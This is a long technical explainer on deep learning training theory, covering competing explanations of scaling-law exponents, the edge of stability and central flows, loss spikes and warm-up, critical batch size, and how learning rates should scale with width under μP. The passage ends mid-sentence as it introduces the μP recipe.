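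Nobody has a complete list of the skills in a body of text, so the assumption about their frequencies is hard to check. Michaud and colleagues grouped a language model's predictions by the similarity of their gradients, treated each group as a skill, and tentatively found a power law that agreed with the measured scaling exponent. But they fitted that exponent without a term for irreducible loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, re-fitted the same measurements with that term and got an exponent nearly twice as large, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

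*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in skill frequencies from a more basic model of the data instead of assuming it. In this derivation, networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, which would give the same exponents without requiring skills to be learned in a strict order.

### Predicting the data exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurable statistics. Its theory covers training limited only by the amount of data, and it has four steps.

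1. Let H_n be the average surprisal of the next token for a perfect predictor that sees only the n tokens before it. More context helps, but with diminishing returns: H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).
2. Tokens n positions apart are correlated, meaning that some pairs occur at that distance more or less often than chance would give. The strength of the correlation falls as n^(−β).
3. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A model can therefore detect real ones only up to a distance n*, where n*^(−β) equals D^(−1/2). This gives n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
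4. If the model quickly learns everything within that distance, its loss is close to H at n*, and so

L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)), or b = γ/(2β)

More data helps, on this account, because it lets the model use context from further back. On TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by language models, ten times the data extends the usable distance about 3.7 times and cuts the excess loss by about 35%. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

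| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. The measured exponents overlapped the predicted range in fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and to all 8 points on WikiText. Dividing the data axis by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ also made the loss curves for different context lengths coincide, as predicted. On TinyStories, errors at short distances shrank faster than the overall loss, as step 4 requires.

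Unlike the others, this theory predicts the learning curve without fitting any parameters to it. It still needs some trained models, because counting all contexts of length n is infeasible. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from how the loss of a well-trained model varies with context length. Several architectures gave consistent curves, so γ seems to be a property of the text. The test covers only short distances, a few tens of tokens even with the most data, while current models accept contexts of over 100,000. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first.

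*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) raises the more serious objection that the data analysis ignores the irreducible loss. On a logarithmic plot, the slope of the total loss is the true exponent multiplied by the fraction of the loss that is reducible. If the true exponent were 1/3 and half of the loss were irreducible, the plot would show a slope of about 0.17, in the middle of the range that Cagnetta and colleagues predict and measure. Because they left the irreducible loss out of both γ and b, their comparison is internally consistent, but their exponents cannot be compared directly with Chinchilla's 0.37.

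### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data contain none. They connected 8,192 nodes at random with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Nearly all nodes have a similar number of neighbours, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially, so neither follows a power law. The sequences are also discrete, with no obvious underlying smooth surface. The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still followed a power law in both model size and amount of data. The power-law fits had about 7 times less squared error than exponential fits for model size, and about 24 times less for data.

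They then made the data gradually more like language. First they generated text from a table of how often each token follows another in web pages, then from small transformers trained on those pages, and finally they used the pages themselves. The average exponents were:

| Training data | Size exponent a | Data exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the 8,192-node graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
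| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The experiment shows that loss can follow a power law without power laws in the data. Language models' exponents may still depend on the data, and the table suggests that they do, at least for small models. Simply counting transitions in the random walks would give b = 1, so even the first row needs an explanation. The fitted values are also sensitive to the range of points included, and a smaller graph with 1,000 nodes gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that perfect tuning at every size might remove the power law in model size, because small models often fail to learn what they could represent.

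Superposition is one way a power law could arise inside the network. A transformer of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers, and it appears to store many more than m features in that list by giving them overlapping directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies a toy model of this. With weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, and the loss is the total frequency of the rest. This is the same sum as in the skills model, and the exponent depends on the data. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

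Fits to open language models gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match does not identify the cause, because the analysis treats tokens as the features and measures overlaps only in each model's last layer. A better test would be to change the width or the feature statistics and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

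The other mechanism concerns training time and predicts an exponent of 1/3. A softmax is the operation that turns a list of scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The larger the scores, the more of the probability goes to the top option, but no finite scores give it everything. Suppose that the correct distribution is sharply peaked and the network already ranks the options correctly, so that only the overall size of the scores, s, still has to grow. The remaining errors come from inputs where the top two options nearly tie, and the share of such inputs shrinks as 1/s, so the loss does too. Gradient descent increases s at a rate given by the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². With T as the sum of the learning rates so far,

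ds/dT ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ T^(1/3) and L − E ∝ T^(−1/3)

The derivation assumes that near-ties occur in the data, but not that the data follow a power law. In single-pass training with similar settings, T is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so b is also about 1/3.

Liu and colleagues tested this in toy networks with one softmax at the output and another in the middle. The loss fell as T^(−1/3) if either softmax had to learn a peaked distribution, and could fall much faster if neither did. Language models also have many softmaxes, because attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, uses one to weight each token. In Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints, the scores in some attention layers grew roughly as T^(1/3) late in training, but the output scores did not. Liu and colleagues then trained a small model on another model's raw output scores,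 bypassing the output softmax. The loss still had a tail with exponent 1/3, so the output softmax cannot be the only cause. They did not run the matching experiment on a language model's attention, so the evidence that attention is a cause is still correlational.

### The universality hypothesis

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these mechanisms with a third, in which a transformer's layers make similar, partly independent corrections whose errors average out as 1/depth. They propose that

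L = c_T/T^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible loss. Their hypothesis is that the exponents are the same for a whole class of models, including current language models, and that changes to the data or architecture alter only the coefficients c_T, c_m and c_ℓ. (Peraza Coppola and colleagues also write of universality, but they mean that networks with different small nonlinearities behave alike at large data; their exponents still depend on the data.)

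A transformer with width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best ratio of width to depth, both grow as the cube root of the parameter count N, so the size exponent a is 1/3. With the time exponent b also equal to 1/3, the compute exponent ab/(a+b) is 1/6, or about 0.167, which is between the values from the two Chinchilla fits, 0.154 and 0.178. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for width and depth is weaker, since they fitted three constants to only six Pythia models. The Chinchilla data and a third model family, Farseer, also agree with the formula.

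Agreement with a fitted formula is weak evidence here, as the two sets of Chinchilla constants showed. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same Chinchilla data separately at each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. Their own experiments are even harder to reconcile with fixed exponents. All of the models in their table had two layers and differed only in width. At fixed depth, the parameter count grows somewhere between the first and second power of the width m, so a loss proportional to 1/m should give a size exponent between 1/2 and 1. The values in the table roughly fit this range. But models trained on web pages had an exponent of only 0.35 in a second set of runs, which used a different rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with width. Liu and Gore could fairly reply that their formula holds only for large, well-trained models,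 but the hypothesis then needs a rule, stated in advance, for which models count.

### Experiments that could separate the theories

The most direct test is to change the training text and keep everything else fixed. If the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues is right, b should equal γ/(2β) for each dataset. If the exponent is universal, b should stay near 1/3 and only the coefficient should change. TinyStories and WikiText are too similar to distinguish these two predictions, because the error ranges on their predicted exponents nearly touch. The experiment needs texts with very different statistics, and training runs long enough to estimate the irreducible loss precisely.

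A second test would separate the effect of data from that of training steps. Doubling the batch size, with the number of steps and the learning rates held fixed, would double the tokens the model sees but leave T unchanged. If the sample of text limits the loss, the excess should fall by about 12% at b = 0.185. If the softmax mechanism limits it, the excess should hardly change, provided that the batches were already large enough for gradient noise not to matter. Muennighoff and colleagues' results on repeated text are mixed evidence. Early repetitions are nearly as good as new text, as they should be if steps are the limit, but later ones are not. However, Liu and Gore say that the data must be large and diverse enough before steps become the limit.

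Both families could also be right at different times. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training, while the output probabilities are still spread out, and settle at 1/3 once the probabilities become peaked. The curve of excess loss would then get steeper on a logarithmic plot. Subtracting too much irreducible loss also makes the curve steeper, and subtracting too little flattens it, so this test again depends on a good estimate of E.

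### Improving a model

At a compute exponent of 1/6, halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute. Lowering the coefficient by 10% has the same effect as using about 1.9 times the compute, at every scale. Raising the exponent to 1/5 would reduce the compute needed for each halving from 64 times to 32 times, so the advantage would grow with each further halving.

If the data determines the exponents, it makes sense to look for text with better statistics, or for ways to select it. Architecture could matter as well. Sharma and Kaplan predict that the best architectures will map the same data onto a lower-dimensional surface than others do. Cagnetta and colleagues mention that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, need fewer examples than transformers to learn some toy hierarchical data. They do not know whether anything similar holds for natural language.

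If the exponents are universal, most changes to data, architecture or optimizer will change only the coefficients. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a recent optimizer that seems to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. The coefficients also determine the best way to split a compute budget between model size and data. In Liu and Gore's formula, the optimal number of tokens per parameter depends on the cube of the ratio of the data coefficient to the size coefficient, so a 10% increase in the data coefficient raises that number by about a third. Improving the exponent would mean removing the mechanism that produces it. Liu and colleagues suggest building in some knowledge of which earlier tokens are likely to matter, so that attention does not have to become so sharply peaked, but they acknowledge that picking a few relevant items out of very many may be unavoidable.

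## How the learning rate limits the curvature of the loss

Scaling laws describe the loss that training reaches with a learning rate tuned beforehand. The learning rate also limits how sharply the loss can curve around the weights that training finds. In full-batch training, where every step uses the whole dataset, this limit is 2 divided by the learning rate. Researchers can explain it better than they can explain the exponent of any scaling law.

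### The threshold on a quadratic

Take a loss of λx²/2, which has its minimum at x = 0 and the same curvature, λ, everywhere. Its slope at x is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηλx(t) = (1 − ηλ) x(t)

The steps converge if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means λ < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x switches sides of the minimum each time but shrinks to 0.5% of its starting size after 50 steps. At a curvature of 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large as at the start.

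A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and each of its eigenvalues is the curvature along the corresponding eigenvector. On a quadratic loss, the one-dimensional rule applies separately along each eigenvector, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes training diverge. Researchers call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness.

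Textbook optimization theory rests on a related result, the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, one step lowers the loss by at least η(2 − ηℓ)/2 times the squared length of the gradient. This guaranteed decrease is positive only for η below 2/ℓ and is largest at η = 1/ℓ, so the standard advice is to keep the learning rate well below 2 divided by the sharpness.

### The edge of stability

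In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured how the sharpness changes during full-batch training of real networks. They first trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 2/600, which was low enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose for the rest of training. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

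At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, farther each time, just as on a quadratic. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic the swings would have kept growing, but here training continued, with the sharpness at or just above 200 until the end. The loss rose briefly many times but fell over the long run. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

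The pattern held for many architectures, including a transformer trained on text. A low enough learning rate keeps the sharpness below the threshold, but training then takes far longer. With infinitely small steps, the sharpness of VGG, a standard image network, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 on CIFAR-10. Keeping it below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

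These results are hard to reconcile with the textbook account. At the edge, the condition of the descent lemma fails, so convergence proofs that assume a bounded sharpness or a steadily falling loss do not apply. The quadratic approximation predicts that training will diverge, but it doesn't. Following the standard advice, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues reset the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which lowers the loss every time. The network trained much faster when they fixed the learning rate at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the loss often went up.

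### Self-stabilization

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training doesn't diverge by using the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. In a valley that narrows along its length, let z be the position along the valley, x the distance from its floor, and S(z) the curvature across it. The walls add S(z)x²/2 to the loss. The slope of this term along the valley is S′(z)x²/2, so gradient descent moves towards the wider part. Because x is squared, it does so from either wall.

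In a network, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, and y is the amount by which the sharpness, S, exceeds 2/η. The cycle has four stages:

1. While x is tiny, each step raises the sharpness by ηα, where α = −∇L · ∇S. This number is positive when going downhill on the loss also means going uphill on the sharpness.
2. Once y is positive, the swings grow, because each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy).
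3. As x grows, the third-order term starts to matter, and the change in sharpness per step becomes η(α − βx²/2), where β is the squared length of ∇S. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness falls.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/η, so y is negative and the swings shrink. The cycle then starts again.

After a change of variables, a smoothed version of these equations is the standard model of predator and prey populations. Meanwhile, training continues in all the other directions. In effect, gradient descent minimizes the loss under the constraint that the sharpness stays at or below about 2/η.

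Damian and colleagues found that their equations closely tracked the loss and sharpness of two small image networks and a two-layer transformer, all trained with squared error. For some other runs, especially with logistic loss, they needed a more elaborate version of the equations. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that also supports the causal claim. When Jastrzębski and colleagues removed the movement along the sharpest direction from SGD's steps, the sharpness rose further than usual.

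The derivation assumes progressive sharpening (α > 0) and only one unstable direction. In real runs, several eigenvalues reach 2/η one after another, and the oscillations along the corresponding directions affect each other, often chaotically.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handle several unstable directions by averaging over the oscillations instead of following them. Positive and negative values of x cancel in the average, but x² does not. With one unstable direction, the averaged weights follow

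dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x² and the second term acts as a penalty on sharpness. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, and that value is 2α/β, the balance point in stage 3 of the cycle. The equation therefore has no constants to fit. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the weights simply follow the gradient. With several unstable directions, a matrix takes the place of σ².

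Along this smooth path, called the central flow, the loss never rises. The real training curve is jagged and higher because the run bounces between the valley walls. This adds σ²/η to the loss on average, where σ is the typical size of the swing. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, for example, the extra loss is 0.4.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the central flow with real training runs. For a transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the real weights stayed close to the flow but moved far from the path that infinitely small steps would take. The flow predicted the size of the oscillations in three unstable directions at once, even though individual swings looked erratic. It was similarly accurate for several other architectures. Few other results in deep learning come as close to a theory in the strict sense, though the derivation is informal. The predictions get worse at higher learning rates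 and after large loss spikes, and small errors can build up over a long run. The problems with spikes and accumulated errors are more common with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error.

### Mini-batches and language models

With mini-batches, the sharpness of the full loss stays below 2/η, and it is lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does settle at 2/η. Each step of SGD depends on the loss of one batch, so they measured the curvature of that loss along the batch's own gradient:

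batch sharpness = E[g · Hg] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian for one batch, and E is the average over batches. In image networks, this quantity rose to 2/η and stayed there across a range of batch sizes and learning rates.

Oscillation alone would have proved little, because noisy gradients make SGD oscillate even where the loss is flat. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the settings during training to make the oscillations larger. Changes made before batch sharpness reached 2/η only widened the oscillations, but the same kind of change made the loss jump once batch sharpness had reached that value.

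Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian rescaled by these averages. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated training at various multiples of the real learning rate. If the smallest multiple at which the simulation diverges is near 1, the run is at the edge of stability.

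They first had to remove another source of divergence, the Hessians' negative eigenvalues, which were usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Along a direction with curvature −c, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηc, which exceeds 1 at any learning rate. Gradient descent on the quadratic approximation therefore always diverges, although real training does not. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity and found it throughout pretraining.

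After correcting for it, they found many runs at the edge of stability, but not all. Runs left the edge when the learning rate fell far enough, and some never returned, so a finished language model need not be at the edge. Runs with small batches also stayed away from it. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, about ten times the simulated threshold, the final loss was worse. These models are small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the largest runs. It may also depend on the optimizer. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines this for Muon, with models of up to a billion parameters.

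### Loss spikes and warm-up

Large training runs sometimes show sudden jumps in the loss, much larger than the ripples at the edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano trace some jumps in SGD to a run of batches with unusually high curvature. With Adam, the loss can spike even without such batches. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) includes experiments on the loss θ²/2, whose curvature is constant. As the gradients shrink, so do the averages that Adam divides by, and the effective step can grow until it is too large for the curvature.

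*Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) also attributes spikes to the shape of the loss, which it describes as fairly flat in a narrow core and very steep outside it. In this account, the core shrinks during training, and spikes occur once Adam's typical step is about as wide as the core and can land in the steep region. The paper also reports a nearly straight boundary between settings with and without spikes, 1 − β₂ ∝ 1 − β₁, where β₁ and β₂ set how long Adam remembers past gradients and their squares. It cites rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic as another cause. A spike alone therefore doesn't show that the learning rate was too high.

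Self-stabilization helps explain learning-rate warm-up. If the learning rate starts far above what the initial sharpness allows, the weights may diverge before the third-order term can reduce the sharpness. Damian and colleagues suggest that raising the learning rate in small steps gives each round of oscillation time to reduce it.

*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) offers a different reason. It finds that early in training, the curvature is at most a linear function of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. A high loss therefore allows high curvature, and the safe learning rate rises as the loss falls. A schedule based on this limit, with one adjustable number, could match a tuned linear warm-up on language and vision models. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves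 that warm-up speeds up gradient descent under a similar assumption. This limit and progressive sharpening, where curvature rises as the loss falls, can both be true at different stages of training, because the limit is only an upper one and the sharpness often dips before it starts to climb.

### Do flat solutions generalize better?

Test data give a slightly different loss surface from training data, and in a flat region a small shift in the surface should raise the loss only slightly. Many researchers have therefore argued that flat solutions generalize better. Andreyev and Beneventano cite many studies in which smaller batches led to flatter solutions and better results on new data. They also cite good results from methods designed to find flat regions. In an experiment by Damian and colleagues, full-batch training generalized better at higher learning rates.

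However, two networks can compute the same function and have very different sharpness. For example, the network f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b. If its only training example is x = 1 with correct answer 10, the loss (ab − 10)²/2 is zero whenever ab = 10, and the sharpness there is a² + b². The sharpness is 20 when a and b are both √10, and 101 when a = 10 and b = 1. Gradient descent at η = 0.05, where the threshold is 40, could settle at the first solution but not at the second. The two networks give the same output for every input, so this would make no difference to test error.

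The network's confidence also affects the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explain that with cross-entropy, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training because the network separates the classes by wider margins. Multiplying its output scores by a large number would also lower the sharpness, without changing any classifications. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalization.

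So sharpness as usually measured cannot by itself determine how well a network generalizes. A measure that ignores such rescalings might do better. The experiments with batch size and learning rate don't settle whether sharpness affects generalization, because these settings change the whole path of training along with the sharpness. The question matters less for language models trained on each text only once, since every batch is then new data.

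### Why sharpness rises

The explanations of the edge of stability all assume that sharpness is already rising. The two-weight network gives some idea of why it might rise. If both weights start at 0.1 and the learning rate is low, the sharpness starts near 10, falls to 5 halfway to the solution, and then rises to 20. It rises because each weight multiplies the effect of the other, so the output becomes more sensitive to both as they grow.

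Theorists have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in several simple models. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists proofs for two-layer linear networks and for a class of regression models, and links sharpening to changes in a network's internal features. This fits what Cohen, Kaur and colleagues observed in very wide networks, whose features can stay almost fixed and which sharpen less. They also found less sharpening in shallow networks and on easy tasks. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) studies such effects in a minimal model. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that for certain starting weights the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. In that model, training moves the examples closer to the boundary between the classes, where the logistic loss curves most.

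*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) claims more generally that sharpness rises only if the level at which it would stabilize is higher than its initial value and the effective learning rate allows it to rise. This condition could be useful, but it would explain the rise only if one could calculate the stable level in advance. For VGG on CIFAR-10, that would mean deriving a peak near 2,200 from the architecture and the data, which none of these results does.

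## Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Developers cannot tune the largest models by trial and error, because each run takes too much compute. Instead, they tune small models and then work out how each setting should change as batch size, width and depth increase. Some of the rules for doing this follow from simple arithmetic, and others are fitted to data.

### Learning rate and batch size

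Under the linear scaling rule for SGD, a developer who doubles the batch size B also doubles the learning rate η. Training on the same number of examples now takes half as many steps, so each step must move the weights twice as far. The average gradient over B examples has a variance proportional to 1/B, so each step adds noise with a variance proportional to η²/B. Doubling both η and B doubles this variance, but with half as many steps, the total noise stays the same. Simon and colleagues report that the trajectory often stays nearly the same under this rule.

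When gradients are mostly noise, the typical gradient size that Adam divides by shrinks as 1/√B, where B is the batch size. Doubling the batch therefore lengthens the steps by a factor of √2 at a fixed learning rate. To double the step length, the learning rate only has to increase by another factor of √2, so it should grow as the square root of the batch size.

Both rules stop working once the batch is large enough to give an accurate gradient, because the curvature of the loss then limits the step. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) found that the best learning rate for SGD rose linearly with batch size and then levelled off. For Adam, it rose as a power of batch size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1 depending on the task, before levelling off. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports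 an exponent of 0.56, based on four batch sizes between 256,000 and 2 million tokens.

When the batch size changes, it may be better with AdamW to keep the learning rate, η, fixed and adjust the weight decay, λ. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so old updates fade over about 1/(ηλ) steps. With a batch of B tokens and a run of D tokens, that is a fraction B/(ηλD) of the run. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the best value of this fraction stays the same as the batch grows, so with η and D fixed, λ should grow in proportion to B. In a 610-million-parameter model, tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning η at six of eight batch sizes, by at most 0.032.

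### The critical batch size

Larger batches let more processors work in parallel, but beyond some size the extra examples mostly repeat what the others already say about the gradient. McCandlish and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off. Their gradient noise scale, B_noise, is roughly the variance of the gradients of single examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In a quadratic approximation with the best learning rate, a step with batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the progress of a noise-free step. If B_noise stays constant, reaching a given loss takes

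S = S_min (1 + B_noise/B) steps and E = B · S = E_min (1 + B/B_noise) examples

where S_min is the number of steps with unlimited batches and E_min = B_noise · S_min is the smallest possible number of examples. Therefore

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. For a run with S_min = 10,000 steps and E_min = 10 billion tokens, it is 1 million tokens:

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Total tokens |
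|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. Increasing the batch size from there to 4 million tokens saves 7,500 steps but uses 30 billion more tokens.

McCandlish and colleagues fitted this curve to training runs on tasks ranging from digit recognition to video games, and it matched most of them well. The noise scale also predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. Bergsma and colleagues later found that the curve fits language models well too, except at very small batch sizes.

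The noise scale has been less reliable. Its usual form assumes plain SGD and a loss that curves equally in all directions, and neither holds for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in OLMo, a family of open language models. They started several branches from the same checkpoint, each with a different batch size and a learning rate set by the square-root rule, and trained each on 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical size as the largest batch that raised the loss by no more than 0.01, an arbitrary tolerance. During training, it rose quickly from near zero, then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, in both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. When they retrained the smaller model with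 a batch size that grew during training, it reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

Researchers have also revised their view of what the critical batch size depends on. Kaplan and colleagues treated it as a function of the loss, so a larger model trained on the same text should tolerate larger batches because its loss is lower. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of model size and data in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. In its fits, making the model eight times larger raises the critical size by about 20% if the amount of data is fixed, but by a factor of 2.7 if the data grow in proportion. The paper defines the critical size as the batch size that produces a 20% overhead. On the curve of McCandlish and colleagues, that batch size is about a fifth of the critical size in the table, so the two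 kinds of estimate are not interchangeable.

The formula also implies that a batch of one uses the fewest tokens, but experiments with AdamW have repeatedly found a best batch size that grows with the amount of data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) lists fitted laws for this growth, with exponents from 0.38 to 0.69. For sequences of 2,048 tokens, these laws give batches of 1 to 3 million tokens for a run on 100 billion tokens, but 6 to 76 million for a run on 10 trillion.

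Part of the conflict may arise because some of the laws were fitted with a β₂ that was wrong for small batches. β₂ sets how quickly old gradients fade from Adam's running average of squared gradients. At β₂ = 0.95, a gradient loses half its weight in about 14 steps, which covers some 7,000 sequences at a batch size of 512 but only 14 at a batch size of one. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) kept this half-life fixed in tokens, which meant raising β₂ to 0.9999 for a batch size of one. Training was then stable, and in a model with 30 million parameters, all four optimizers tested did best at the smallest batch size.

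### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Each neuron in a hidden layer adds up n weighted inputs, where n is the width of the layer before it. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n times the size of a weight. Developers therefore make the initial weights proportional to 1/√n.

In each training step, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η, in a direction that depends on the sign of its input. The n changes therefore tend to push the sum the same way rather than cancel, and their total is proportional to nη. With the same η, a step changes the neuron's output about 16 times as much at width 4,096 as at width 256, so the best learning rate falls roughly as 1/n.

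Unlike a hidden layer, an embedding table looks up one row per token and does not sum across the network's width, so its learning rate should not shrink as the width grows. A developer who uses one learning rate for the whole network must set it either too high for the hidden layers or too low for the embedding.

### Lazy and rich training

The scale of a network's output affects how far its weights have to move. For example, the network f(x) = α(ab − 1)x has two weights, a and b, that both start at 1, so its output starts at zero. If the correct output at x = 1 is 1, then with α = 100 the product ab only has to reach 1.01, and each weight grows by 0.5%. With α = 0.1, ab has to reach 11, and each weight more than triples.

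When the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀ describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In lazy training, a network's internal features stay almost as they were at the start, and the network only learns how to combine them. In rich training, the features change to suit the task.

Lazy training is easy to analyse. For a squared-error loss of (f − y)²/2, one step on an example x′ with correct answer y′ changes the output for any input x by

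−η · K(x, x′) · (f(x′) − y′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel, K, measures how similarly a network's outputs on two inputs depend on its weights. In lazy training K stays fixed, so the problem reduces to linear regression, and theorists can calculate the final function and its expected test error. But these calculations often overestimate how much data a real network needs, because they leave out changes in the features.

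Widening a network makes training lazy if the output weights shrink only as 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons. The neurons can then change the output by about 1 if each shifts by about 1/√n in a helpful direction, so each neuron shifts less as the network widens. If the output weights shrink as 1/n, each neuron must shift by an amount that doesn't depend on the width to change the output as much, and training stays rich.

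Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the effect of output scale in a teacher-student experiment, which Simon and colleagues reproduce. A student network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a teacher with three, on two-dimensional inputs. When the student's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Both runs used the same width, so a wide network doesn't have to be lazy. The experiment is tiny, though, and gives no estimate of how lazy a language model is.

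### Maximal update parameterization

Yang and Hu looked for scaling rules that keep both the activations and their changes at each step about the same size at any width. The result is maximal update parameterization, or μP. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compare it with standard scaling for a transformer trained with AdamW. In their comparison, the standard version already has the 1/n rule, but applies it to every layer:

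| Setting | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embedding | 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n |
| Learning rate, output layer | 1/n | 1/n |
| Learning rate, normalization layers | 1/n | constant |
| Initial variance, hidden weights | 1/n | 1/n |
| Initial variance, output weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Attention scores divided by (d = size of one attention head) | √d | d |

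As a recipe, μP has three steps:

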